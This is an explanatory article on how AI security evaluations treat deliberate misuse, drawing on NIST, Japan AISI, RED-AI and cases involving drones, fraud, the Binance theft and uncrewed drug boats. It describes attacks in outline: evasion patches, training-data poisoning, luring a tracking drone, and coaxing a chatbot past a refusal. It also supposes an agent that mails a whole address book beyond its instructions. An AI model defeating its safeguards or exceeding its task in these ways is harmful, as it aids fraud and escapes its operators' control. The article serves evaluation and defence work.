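# Deliberate misuse of AI as a scenario in security evaluations

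## What does a security evaluation of an AI system test?

A security evaluation of an AI system is a structured test of how someone could attack or abuse it. It ends in a report that lists the weaknesses the testers found and recommends remedies. Developers run such tests on chatbots, driver-assistance software, face-recognition gates and other products in which a model trained on data makes decisions or produces text, images or actions. Evaluators usually examine what an outsider could do to the system. They later began to examine misuse too, in which a person uses the unaltered system to harm other people. For this they mostly used methods they had developed for attacks.

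### Who orders the test and what comes out of it

Many evaluations rely on a red team, people who play the adversary to find out what one could achieve. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. It includes "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system" among the things to look for.

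The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out a fifteen-step process for testing systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The manager responsible for the system, or the company's information security department, proposes the test with a schedule and a cost estimate, and senior management decides whether to go ahead. The person who plans and carries out the attacks must be independent of that manager and may come from an outside firm. Experts in the system's field join the team, which for a medical product would mean doctors, pharmacists, nurses or lawyers who know health law.

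The team then decides how much it should know about the system before attacking. In a black-box test, it starts with no inside knowledge, like most real attackers. In a white-box test, it sees the design and can look for the worst that a well-informed attacker could do. After the attacks, the team records every scenario it tried, the exact inputs that worked, why it counted them as successes, and whether the system's operators noticed. The system's manager uses this record to write a final report on the consequences for the business and draft an improvement plan, which management approves. The last step is to check the repairs, if necessary by attacking again.

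Microsoft divides the work in much the same way. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), its AI red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

An evaluation that finds no successful attacks doesn't prove that a system is secure. Language models can answer the same input differently each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed on a later try. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore tells teams to decide in advance what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attempt. Real attackers also aren't bound by the evaluation's deadline or budget.

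### Threat models and scenarios

Whether a system is secure depends on who is trying to break it, so evaluators write down their assumptions about attackers in a threat model. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) explains a threat model as a description of the possible attackers, their capabilities and their objective. Rescorla lists several parties that could turn malicious in an ordinary AI product: the company that supplies the model, the sources of its training data, the customers, and whoever controls the outside data and systems that the model uses. Customers are included because they may try to get a model to do something its provider never intended, such as help with a biological weapon.

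A scenario makes the threat model specific. The Japan AI Safety Institute uses two kinds: risk scenarios and attack scenarios. A risk scenario describes what could go wrong, where in the system, and with what effect. An attack scenario is the plan for making it happen, covering the point of access, the environment and the combination of techniques. Suppose a language model translates users' requests into commands that a company's server executes. The risk scenario is that an attacker gets the server to run any command, even one that shuts down the entire system. The attack scenario specifies how the attacker reaches the model and what text the model receives.

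The risk of a scenario combines its likelihood with its impact, meaning how much damage it would do. A common shorthand is to multiply the two, so a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million counts as a risk of $20,000 a year. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because it depends on the application.

### Four classic attacks

An office door with a camera can illustrate all four. The door opens when its AI model recognises an employee's face.

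In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input so that a trained model makes an error. For example, a stranger wears glasses with a special pattern, and the face recognition system at a door identifies the stranger as the director. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the model's training data. For example, someone secretly adds photographs of the stranger under an employee's name, and months later the system lets the stranger in.

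In extraction, the attacker copies the model by submitting thousands of faces, recording the answers and using them to build a second model that behaves like the first. Inversion works backwards from the model's answers to its training data. The attacker gradually adjusts an image until the model identifies it as a particular employee with the highest possible confidence, which produces a likeness of that employee's face.

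Real models have been attacked in these ways. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which image-recognition models mistook altered stop signs for speed limit signs and misidentified people wearing glasses in high-security settings. A form of extraction now happens on an industrial scale. Rescorla recounts Anthropic's report that Chinese AI laboratories had queried its models without authorisation to help train their own, and that one of them, Moonshot AI, had more than 3 million exchanges with the models. That many queries are easy to hide in a large provider's traffic. OpenAI, for example, reportedly served over 2 billion a day in 2025.

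All four attacks first harm the system or its owner. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) links eleven types of attack to the damage each does to the system, using security specialists' three traditional headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Extraction and inversion breach confidentiality by exposing secrets. Evasion and poisoning mainly damage integrity by making the system do the wrong thing. Attacks on availability slow the system down or waste its computing power.

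Attacks on an AI system can also harm people other than its owner. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) gives the examples of patients whose data leak from a diagnostic AI and of traffic accidents after an automated car's AI goes wrong. In both cases the harm results from a failure of the system, so finding and preventing such failures protects outsiders as well as owners.

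### The same drone, attacked and misused

Some consumer drones follow and film a person. The software draws a box around the person in the camera image and flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) shows how to exploit this with an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracking model draw the box too small. The drone reacts as if the person were walking away and flies closer. The pattern still works at the shorter distance, so the drone keeps approaching until the person can catch it with a net gun or it crashes into the umbrella.

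Their threat model assumes that the drone is within about 20 metres and that the attacker has bought the same type of drone, reverse-engineered its tracking model, and has videos of drones tracking people, though not necessarily the same person or place. Under those assumptions, the umbrella drew a drone the researchers had built dangerously close every time. They then tested the attack without assuming inside knowledge on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. It worked on these too, drawing them close enough to be captured or to crash.

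This is an evasion attack, and a competent security evaluation could find it. The manufacturer would then have something to repair.

Someone could also buy the same drone in a shop, tie a parcel of contraband to it and fly it over a prison wall. US prosecutors allege an operation of this kind in an indictment reported in ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026). They say the accused used six drones to make at least 38 drops into ten federal prisons, starting in September 2023. Some of the accused were prisoners who allegedly used cellphones to schedule the deliveries. Those charges are unproven, but SecurityInfoWatch's *Drone Contraband Delivery at South Carolina Prison Leads to Federal Sentence* (2026) reports that a man is in prison for trying to smuggle contraband into a prison by drone.

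ABC News does not name the drone models, and a drone needs very little AI to carry a parcel, but this hardly affects the comparison. On a smuggling flight, the camera, motors and flight software all work as intended, so a tester looking for faults finds nothing to report. Repairing the umbrella weakness would not stop the deliveries. If anything, it would help the smuggler by making the drone harder to interfere with. The only countermeasure in the news report is a prison alert system that warns staff when a drone is nearby.

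Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system's capabilities to harm others, whether or not anyone attacks the system itself. The person misusing it may be a customer, an insider, the owner, or a stranger who has a copy of it. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, such as a model's refusal to answer, monitoring of users' activity, or limits on who can use the system.

Attack and misuse can overlap. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing a fraudulent email that it would normally refuse to write is attacking a safeguard in order to misuse the model. Vassilev and colleagues call this "misuse enablement", which they define as getting around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. The definition applies only where there is a restriction, and often there is none, because anyone can download an open model, one whose internal numbers are public, and run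 it without the provider's filters. Rescorla notes that versions with the refusals trained out are already widely available.

The two can also conflict. Xie and colleagues point out that the person under the umbrella may be the target of a stalker. In that case, the attack on the drone is self-defence against its misuse.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Evaluators can't measure misuse by searching for faults, so they measure the speed, scale or success that a misuser gains from the AI system. This gain is called uplift. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds beyond what misusers could already do with other tools.

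Take an invented fraudster who sends begging letters under false names. Every recipient who falls for one pays $500.

| How the fraudster works | Letters a day | Recipients who pay | Takings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 2 in 100 | $1,000 |
| With a free downloadable model | 800 | 3 in 100 | $12,000 |
| With a new AI system | 1,000 | 3 in 100 | $15,000 |

Compared with working by hand, the new system gives the fraudster ten times the scale and one and a half times the success rate, a large uplift that raises the takings fifteenfold. But a fraudster without access to the new system would use the existing free model, so the new system adds $3,000 a day to the harm, a fifth of what the fraudster takes with it. If safeguards on the new system block the fraudster nine days out of ten, the marginal risk, which is the expected addition to the harm, is $300 a day.

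The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison, and people who disagree about the danger of a system often disagree about that choice. Rescorla argues that safeguards on the leading closed models will at best push well-funded attackers onto open models, with results slightly behind the best available. If so, closed models add little risk from these attackers. They add more risk from people who lack the equipment to run a capable open model themselves. Evaluators can also miss a large cumulative increase in risk if they always compare a new system with the one before. If each system adds $3,000 to the fraudster's daily takings, ten releases add $30,000 a day, even though evaluators found little to worry about in any single release.

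### Where misuse stands in a current framework

Recent frameworks include misuse, at least in writing. The Japan AI Safety Institute requires red teams to cover seven subjects when they write risk scenarios: toxic output; misinformation, disinformation and manipulation; fairness and inclusion; high-risk and unintended use; privacy; security; and robustness. Several of these could include deliberate misuse.

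The working procedure fits such a user less well. The team starts from the system's configuration and identifies the information assets to protect, such as personal data or company know-how. It then looks for ways in and estimates the damage, mainly to the business. In the institute's example of the hijacked server, the consequences are lost sales, a damaged reputation, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits. The sample attacks do include a harmful use, in which a user talks a model into writing a phishing email, but the team can report this as a weakness because the operator had expressly forbidden the model to write one.

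The institute wrote these steps for language models, but they can also be applied to the smuggler's drone. No information asset is lost, nobody has broken into anything, and the manufacturer has made a sale, so the prison deliveries would score close to zero on business impact alone unless the publicity hurt sales. The institute also tells teams to weigh the effect on safety, which it defines as avoiding damage to the lives, bodies or property of "stakeholders", but each team has to decide whether that term includes prison guards.

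## Who misuses an AI system without attacking it?

An attacker makes an AI system fail, leak or disobey its owner, as the person with the patterned umbrella does to a drone. A misuser may have no reason to do this, because in most cases they need the system to work. For example, a smuggler who uses a drone to fly contraband into a prison needs it to fly properly.

A smuggler who uses a drone without tampering with its software harms others but doesn't attack the system. A student who gets a chatbot past a refusal out of curiosity, then closes the window, has attacked a safeguard and harmed nobody. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing a fraudulent email does both, so it helps to check for harm and attack separately. Official documents disagree about which of these people are misusing AI, and some leave out the smuggler altogether.

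### Where NIST draws the line

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants. For AI that classifies or forecasts, such as the face-recognition door, which they call predictive AI, they list three objectives. These match the traditional headings of availability, integrity and confidentiality, though they call the last one privacy. For generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, they add misuse enablement, their term for getting around the owner's restrictions.

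The restrictions Vassilev and colleagues have in mind are defences such as a developer's standing instructions to a model and the training that teaches it to refuse. Developers added these defences to prevent misuse, which gave attackers something new to defeat. The methods for defeating them are often the same whatever the user wants to do afterwards, so Vassilev and colleagues can classify them without discussing the harm.

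Defining misuse as circumventing a system's restrictions makes sense in a catalogue of attacks, but it is a poor definition of misuse in general. It leaves out everyone who uses an unrestricted system, as well as the owner, who sets the restrictions and can lift them. For example, an employer might use the log from a face-recognition door to work out which employees arrive early for union meetings, and then dismiss them. The door is predictive AI, for which the catalogue has no misuse category. Even if it had one, this case would not count under the definition, because the employer has not circumvented any restrictions.

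The wide and narrow meanings of "misuse" are easy to confuse. Vassilev (2025), in the slides for a talk titled *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, describes adversaries as people who deliberately try to disrupt, evade, compromise or misuse "the operation of the model or its output". The employer could fit that description. A few slides later, "Misuse" appears in a list of attackers' objectives, defined more narrowly as circumventing the owner's restrictions. An evaluator who plans tests from that list will test little besides refusals.

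NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), released two months before the catalogue, defines misuse differently. It is the second public draft of voluntary guidelines for companies that develop large general-purpose models. It describes misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, whether or not they have to get around a restriction to do so.

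The draft also separates unauthorised access from unauthorised use. Unauthorised access means that someone without permission gets hold of the model or of information that would help to recreate it. Unauthorised use means that someone with legitimate access, such as a customer with a valid account, uses the model for a purpose that the developer doesn't allow. They may talk the model out of a refusal or just violate the terms of service.

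A customer who gets around a model's refusal is an attacker in the March catalogue and an unauthorised user in the January draft. The draft also covers more people, because violating terms of service takes no technical skill. For example, if a model writes a fraudster's letters without objecting, the fraudster has not bypassed any safeguard but has still used the model for a forbidden purpose.

The draft still leaves out some misusers. Whether access or use is unauthorised depends on what the developer permits, so neither term covers a developer that turns its own model against other people, or a customer whose harmful project the developer has approved. The draft also applies only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which almost certainly excludes the models in a consumer drone or an office door. NIST acknowledges in a footnote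 that people can misuse smaller, specialised models too.

### Definitions that include the owner and the customer

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed a wider definition of "adversary" to NIST while the institute was writing its general framework for AI risk. The definition covers both outside attackers and intended users who take harmful actions with the system. Intended users include customers and members of the organisation itself. A manager who uses the door log against union members would count, though the organisation would have to be willing to list its own managers as possible adversaries.

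They then tell the organisation to record, for each misuse it identifies, whether an adversary would be attacking the AI system or using it to attack "something/someone else". This is more useful for planning an evaluation than a dispute over who counts as an attacker, because testers then know whether to look for a weakness or measure uplift.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, also has a separate heading for harmful misuse. It is in the category "Security and Misuse", alongside headings for attacks specific to AI and ordinary computer security. The category's definition includes any "intentional harmful use of AI capabilities", whether or not the use breaks a restriction or has anyone's permission, so it covers the employer, the smuggler and the fraudster.

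Galdon Clavell and colleagues include this kind of misuse in their taxonomy, but they have run their full procedure, from test to final grade, only on examples from two other categories, privacy and bias. Their main example uses published benchmark results on how often GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, disclosed email addresses. The rate ranged from zero in the mildest test to 84% of trials in the harshest. An auditor can measure a leak like this by testing the model alone. The employer's use of the door log has no comparable failure rate, because the door recognises everyone correctly.

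### Six kinds of misuser

People who misuse AI systems differ mainly in their access to them. In the table, "weights" means a model's internal numbers, which are public if the model is open. An attack-only evaluation looks only for ways to make the system fail, leak or disobey its owner.

| Misuser | Access held | Must the misuser defeat a safeguard? | Who suffers | Would an attack-only evaluation notice? |
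|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | An account, on the provider's terms | Only if the model refuses or a filter blocks the request | Outsiders, such as fraud victims | Only where there is a refusal or filter to defeat |
| Insider | Staff access, sometimes to the weights | Often not | Outsiders, colleagues or the employer | Partly, if testers examine staff access |
| Operator or owner | Full control | No, because the owner sets the safeguards | Employees, customers or people the system watches | No |
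| State agency | Access it has bought, built, demanded by law or stolen | Depends on how it got access | Its own citizens or people abroad | Only a break-in or a defeated safeguard |
| Downloader of open weights | A complete copy | Only refusals trained into the model, which the downloader can train out | Anyone the downloader can reach | No, beyond noting that the refusals are weak |
| Thief of a model | A complete stolen copy | Yes, the security around the weights | The owner, then anyone the thief can reach | The theft, but not what the thief does next |

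Insiders fit awkwardly into NIST's scheme because the draft discusses them mainly under unauthorised access, even though the company itself gave them their access. It describes them as people who may behave maliciously or help an outside attacker. It suggests practical protections, such as logging what employees do with a model, limiting how many may use it, or requiring several employees to open it together. Testers can check all of these, for instance by asking a member of staff to try something forbidden and seeing whether anyone notices.

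A state agency can also be a customer, an owner or a thief. It has its own row because its resources and aims are unusual and the law may permit what it does. An agency that buys a system and uses it to persecute people, while keeping to the contract, may have done nothing unauthorised. NIST's form of misuse scenario is the threat profile, and it says a criminal organisation and a nation state should have separate profiles because they could use the same ability to find software flaws in different ways.

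Developers of open-weight models make most of their choices before release. NIST warns that once the weights are widely available, the developer has very little power to withdraw them or stop people from sharing and modifying them. A licence may forbid harmful uses, which would formally make a downloader who misuses the model an unauthorised user. But the developer has no account to close and usually cannot see what the downloader does.

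Someone who steals a model's weights can use them about as freely as someone who downloads openly released weights, but has to break in first. An ordinary security test can look for ways to do that, and its results matter for preventing misuse as well as for protecting the company's property. If a developer relies on keeping a model secret to prevent misuse, NIST advises it to develop the model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. An evaluation that values the weights at their training cost will understate the loss if the thief can use them to hurt other people.

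Misuse by a system's owner is the hardest kind for an evaluation to address. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's process, the company's management decides whether to hold a test, and few managers will commission one that examines how they might use the system to harm employees or customers.

### Talking a model out of a refusal

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a letter demanding payment of an invented debt. The chatbot refuses at first, but the fraudster persuades it to write the letter, and some recipients pay.

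Vassilev and colleagues would call this an attack, while under NIST's draft it would count as unauthorised use. Both descriptions are accurate, but they draw attention to different parts of the case. An evaluator looking for attacks will report that a user can talk the model into writing text it should refuse, and will recommend stronger refusals.

If the developer follows this advice and the repair works perfectly, the fraudster can instead ask for a polite payment reminder, as thousands of honest businesses do, and mail it to people who owe nothing. The model has no reason to refuse. Recipients still lose money, though perhaps fewer of them pay because the letter is less threatening. By the catalogue's definition, this isn't misuse, because the fraudster hasn't circumvented anything.

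The number of refusals that testers can defeat therefore measures the strength of the safeguard, but it may be a poor measure of the harm. It can make a model look safer than it is if misusers don't need any forbidden text, or more dangerous than it is if the text that testers extract is useless or easy to find elsewhere. To estimate the harm, evaluators would have to measure uplift, which is how much more the fraudster can do with the model than without it.

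### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's provisional explanation, in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, was that the attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to reach an internal system and submit withdrawals. Binance gave a fuller account a few days later, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reported that the hackers had also used a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools.

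The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and says the operation began in June. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the attacker used the AI tool on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal considered this the only new element. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Cybore makes software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, though less obviously to the AI tool.

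The theft was an attack on Binance, but it may not have been an attack on the AI tool. The intruder may have posed as an employee and had the tool do what it normally does for employees, which would be misuse without an attack on the AI. Or the intruder may have had to trick the tool into acting against its instructions, which would be an attack on the AI as well. Segal's description fits either possibility.

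If the tool obeyed an intruder who was logged in as an employee, the definitions again differ. NIST's draft would treat the episode as unauthorised access, which includes getting past security measures to use a model's capabilities without permission. Vassilev and colleagues would probably leave it out, because they assign attacks on the computer systems around a model to traditional cybersecurity. By the test that Barrett and colleagues propose, the intruder used an AI system to attack someone else, in this case the system's owner.

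A company could test for this kind of misuse without knowing how an intruder would get in. The testers would start with an ordinary employee's login and find out which computers and data the AI tool helps them reach. If the tool can reach more than the employee's job requires, the company can narrow its permissions.

It is much less clear how much the AI tool increased the loss. Segal's list of conventional methods suggests that the thieves might have been able to reach the two computers without it. If so, the tool's marginal risk was small, even though it played a part in an enormous theft.

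### Accidents and systems that misbehave

AI systems also harm people when nobody intends it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using other software, might send threatening payment demands to a thousand people who owe nothing. The user may have wanted their money, or may have uploaded the wrong customer list by mistake. Or the user may have asked the agent to collect a few overdue invoices, and it wrote to the entire address book without being told to. The letters are the same in all three cases, but only the user who wanted the money has misused the agent.

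Most of the definitions exclude the wrong list and the overeager agent. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that happen without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy, and NIST's draft leaves out accidental harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues put unintentional failures under reliability because they regard threat modelling and quality assurance as different disciplines. They also have a category for AI agents, and one of its examples is an agent that has permission to delete things and interprets an instruction too broadly.

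The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,700 risks, records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. Deliberate misuse and poisoning a model's training data are both human and intentional, so an evaluator still has to ask whether the target is the system or somebody else.

Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, keep malicious and accidental misuse together but allow teams to separate them. They argue that one precaution can often deal with both. A program that accepts only inputs in a permitted form, for example, will reject a typing error as well as a malicious command. The draft EU AI Act, which they quote, did something similar with the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which doesn't require bad intent.

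This works well for protecting software, but less well for protecting the people who receive the letters. A screen that lists the recipients and asks for confirmation would probably help the user who uploaded the wrong file, because a careless user wants to be stopped. The fraudster would click "yes". A misuser who does run into an obstacle will look for a way around it, and may learn from the warning what to avoid next time. A warning or a closed account would not correct the overeager agent. Its developer would have to retrain it or limit what it can do without approval.

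Evaluators can decide what the user intends when they write a scenario. A provider has to guess a real customer's intent from what the customer types and what the agent does, and may block an honest business that made a mistake. Intent can also change while the agent is running. A user might notice that the agent is writing to people who owe nothing, see the money coming in, and leave it running. The system's own misbehaviour then becomes deliberate misuse, even though the user has given no new instructions.

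## How did misuse enter the security test of an uncrewed ship?

RED-AI, a checklist for red-teaming the AI on uncrewed vessels, has a line about misusers. Without one, an evaluator who works from a checklist probably wouldn't think about them. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) published RED-AI in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, with the results of a trial on a vessel from a joint project of the University of Plymouth and the Royal Navy. They found serious weaknesses in the vessel's AI. Their published results include no worked-out example of how someone could misuse such a vessel, although drug traffickers had by then been experimenting with uncrewed boats for at least nine years.

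### The vessel and its AI

The vessel, Bauza, is an experimental diesel-electric boat that helps hunt submarines. It carries probes that measure sound, temperature and pressure in the water, and it can work in remote seas where a larger ship would be easier to notice. An operator steers it from a control centre through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network.

The satellite link sometimes fails, occasionally for long periods. A boat that has lost contact can stop and drift, or carry on with nobody in control and perhaps hit something. Bauza has an AI module for these periods. An image-recognition model, which the developers trained on pictures of objects at sea, checks images from a forward-facing camera for obstacles. If it detects nothing, the boat continues its mission. If it detects another vessel, the boat stops and waits until the operator is back in contact.

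The International Maritime Organization distinguishes four levels of ship autonomy. At level 3, people control an uncrewed ship remotely, and at level 4 the ship runs itself. Walter and colleagues place Bauza between the two. They describe its software as "AI-lite" because the AI takes full control only when the remote-control link drops.

### From scope to retest

RED-AI has five stages and is structured like a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. In the first stage, the testers and the AI's owner agree on what the testers may attack, where and when, whom to call if something goes wrong, and how to disclose any weaknesses. A heavy boat with sabotaged AI would have been dangerous in a busy port, so for the riskiest tests Walter and colleagues put the same software on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, and kept manual control of the throttle. They worked off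 Plymouth, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory.

The second stage is gathering information for a threat model. The team searched public sources, read internal documents and talked to staff at the marine station. They learned that the AI relied on camera images alone and had no defences against attacks on AI, and that no policy or risk assessment covered such attacks. Some software libraries commonly used in this kind of development had known flaws, though updates would fix most of them.

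In the third stage, the evaluation, the team considered the four classic attacks. For the poisoning attack, they altered training images so that the model would learn to overlook any vessel displaying a particular bright patch. The boat behaved normally until the patch came into view, then ran into the vessel carrying it. Glare and salt on the camera housing affected how well the attack worked. The team also built a tool that caught 71% of the poisoned images, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

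A patch can also fool a model that nobody has poisoned, which is called an evasion attack. Walter and colleagues considered this one of the most likely attacks on Bauza, because someone without inside knowledge could make the patch and would then only have to put it where the boat would pass. Their evidence for this attack is weaker than for poisoning. The patch hid a vessel from the model in their published example, but they had added the patch to the picture digitally. They also fooled the model with slight changes across the whole camera image, but thought this unlikely in practice because an attacker would need access to the boat's computer and could then take control by simpler means.

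The evaluators assessed model extraction and inversion without testing them. The model was easy to recreate, its training data held nothing sensitive, and an outsider could hardly send large numbers of queries to a ship at sea.

In the evaluation stage, the testers also use scenarios to judge how likely each attack is and what it would do. In the most developed scenario, an attacker waits until an autonomous ship reaches a port entrance or a narrow channel, then displays the patch on or near another ship. The two ships collide and traffic stops. Walter and colleagues illustrate the potential cost of a blocked channel with an estimate of $54 billion in lost trade from the grounding of the container ship *Ever Given* in the Suez Canal. Bauza is almost certainly too small to block a canal, so the scenario applies to larger ships that may come later.

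The last two stages are the usual report and retest, with further tests from time to time as new attacks appear. Walter and colleagues left these stages out of their published account. They released highlights of the evaluation and kept the rest confidential.

### One line about misuse

In their review of earlier research, Walter and colleagues list phishing, malware, automated hacking and the design of chemical and biological weapons as malicious uses of AI. They then set these aside to focus on the weaknesses of neural networks, the type of model in Bauza's module.

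The researchers mention misuse again in the scenario stage, writing that evaluators could also consider it, particularly when the AI technology is emerging. They don't explain why new technology deserves special attention. A plausible reason is that there is no record of past misuse to consult, and developers can still change the design.

In the checklist, this becomes "Consider the misuse of the technology." It is the fifth of six items under a heading about robustness against attacks. Most of the others cover matters such as spoofed sensors, sensor failures and the limits of the system's defences. A tester can feed the boat a false sensor reading and observe the result, but there is no comparable way to check whether someone has considered misuse properly, so a few minutes' thought would be enough to mark the item as done.

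The published trial has no misuse scenario. Everyone whose actions Walter and colleagues describe, including the person who blocks the port, attacks the ship's AI. The closest they come to one is a remark that defenders could use the same kind of patch against hostile drones. Somebody must be using those drones to do harm, but they say no more about it.

An evaluator acting on the line would first have to decide who the misuser is. It could be a staff member who borrows Bauza, a thief who tows it away, or a criminal group that builds something similar. The evaluator would then have to work out each step the misuser would take, from getting the boat to causing harm, and what evidence would show that the plan is realistic. RED-AI gives no guidance on any of this.

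The line also comes late in the process, after the team has agreed the scope with the owner and finished gathering information, nearly all of it about software, training data and sensors. Until then, the team has had no reason to look at police reports or ask a coast guard what smugglers are building. The checklist allows for a discussion of ethics "in some applications" when the team sets the scope, and that would be a better time to bring up misuse.

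RED-AI is still a useful security test. Walter and colleagues used it to find weaknesses that the boat's owners needed to know about, and they meant evaluators to adapt it to each system. But an evaluator could follow it conscientiously without considering deliberate misuse, such as smuggling.

### A smuggling boat with a satellite link

On 2 July 2025, Colombia's navy announced that it had seized an uncrewed semi-submersible off its Caribbean coast. Semi-submersibles are hard to see because most of the hull travels below the surface, and traffickers have used crewed ones for decades to carry cocaine north. According to CBS News' *Drone "narco sub" — equipped with Starlink antenna — seized for the first time* (2025), the navy attributed the vessel to the Gulf Clan, Colombia's largest drug trafficking group. The vessel was empty, and the navy believed the traffickers were testing it.

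The fullest analysis, *Uncrewed and Under the Radar* (2025) by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws on estimates by CMCON, the Colombian navy's research centre on maritime drug trafficking. According to CMCON, the boat could carry 1,500 kg of drugs and travel 500 to 800 nautical miles (about 930 to 1,500 km), enough to reach the far shores of Central America. Earlier uncrewed models could carry at most 200 kg for 50 km.

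The boat had a GPS device, two Starlink antennas and two cameras. One camera monitored the route and the other the engine, according to The Maritime Executive's *Colombian Navy Captures Unmanned Narco-Sub with Starlink Connection* (2025). The Maritime Executive says the navy found the boat in April, while RUSI gives the day of the announcement.

It is unclear how much the boat could do by itself. SpaceWar's *Colombia seizes drone narco-submarine for first time* (2025) quotes the navy as referring to "automated navigational technology". Diálogo Américas' *The High-Tech Threat* describes the boat as having autonomous navigation, whereas The Maritime Executive describes it as designed for remote operation. These accounts are compatible, because a boat can follow a programmed route by GPS while someone watches through the satellite link and takes over when necessary. RUSI describes both methods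 as typical of such vessels.

None of these accounts mentions software that recognises other ships and reacts to them, as Bauza's module does. The boat would probably be at about level 3 on the maritime organisation's scale. It may have contained no AI in the sense of a trained model, so it is poor evidence that traffickers already misuse AI, though it is better evidence that they want what ship autonomy offers.

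Traffickers would also have a use for the AI that Walter and colleagues tested. A smuggling boat that depends on Starlink has the same problem as Bauza when the link fails, and a module that kept the boat moving until the link returned could save the shipment. A full cargo would be worth $45 million at CMCON's US wholesale price of $30,000 per kilogram. The traffickers might want to change the rule that stops the boat whenever another vessel appears, and they could do so because they would own the boat.

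### Before and after the seizure

RUSI describes two earlier finds. In November 2014, the Colombian navy discovered an uncrewed vessel at an abandoned camp on the country's Pacific side. Another boat was apparently meant to tow it and then release it to travel on alone. In June 2022, Spanish authorities found three remotely operated semi-submersibles being built near Cádiz to move drugs across the Strait of Gibraltar.

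An Indian case is harder to classify. CBS News reports that in November 2024 police seized methamphetamine worth $4.25 billion from a vessel steered remotely through Starlink. A year later, RUSI did not include it among uncrewed vessels and said that no loaded ones had been intercepted.

Smugglers have kept using crewed boats since the Colombian seizure. In January 2026, Portuguese authorities stopped a semi-submersible near the Azores with four people and nearly nine tons of cocaine aboard, according to Small Wars Journal's *Narco Sub Seized Near Azores with £520m of Cocaine* (2026). That is about six times the capacity of the uncrewed boat. The French navy intercepted two more crewed semi-submersibles in the Atlantic on 12 and 17 November 2026. No further seizure of an uncrewed drug boat appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

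RUSI argues that traffickers may already use uncrewed boats regularly, since patrols would have trouble finding them. That is possible, but the lack of seizures could also mean that the boats are still unreliable or too small to be worth the trouble. Universidad del Rosario's *Prospectiva sobre el uso de embarcaciones no tripuladas en el tráfico marítimo* (2025) sets out a student project for CMCON on how traffickers might use uncrewed vessels up to 2035.

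### What changes when nobody is aboard

A semi-submersible usually needs a crew of three for a voyage of several days. RUSI assumes that each crew member weighs 80 kg, so leaving them ashore frees 240 kg for cocaine, not counting the weight of their food and water. At $30,000 per kilogram, the extra cocaine is worth about $7 million a trip. CMCON estimates that the equipment for remote control and automation costs no more than $50,000.

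Both figures are rough. CMCON estimated the equipment cost by comparison with the price of Tesla cars. RUSI describes the $7 million as profit, but it is the extra cocaine's wholesale value in the United States, and if a boat can only reach Central America, someone else has to carry the cargo the rest of the way. Even so, a tenth of the $7 million would be fourteen times the equipment cost.

The larger drawback is the risk of losing the boat, because nobody is aboard to restart an engine. Suppose a boat can carry 1,500 kg of cocaine without a crew and 1,260 kg with one, and that crewed boats always arrive. The uncrewed boat then delivers more on average only if it fails on fewer than about one voyage in six. RUSI suggests that traffickers have tested recent prototypes empty because they know about this risk.

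Traffickers may accept some losses in return for secrecy. They don't have to find people willing to make a dangerous journey, and fewer people know about the shipment. If a patrol stops the boat, there is no crew to tell the police where it came from or who sent it. Juana Cabezas, a Colombian researcher quoted by CBS News, made a similar point about how hard it is to trace shipments to the people in charge.

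For the police, the difference between crewed and uncrewed boats is clearest when a boat carries no drugs. The French navy found none on a boat it stopped on 17 November. *France's navy intercepts semi-submersible suspected of drug trafficking* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the prosecutor's explanation that the authorities arrested the two crew members because of the boat's location, its lack of a flag and the items aboard. If the boat had been uncrewed, the authorities would have had similar grounds for suspicion but nobody to arrest.

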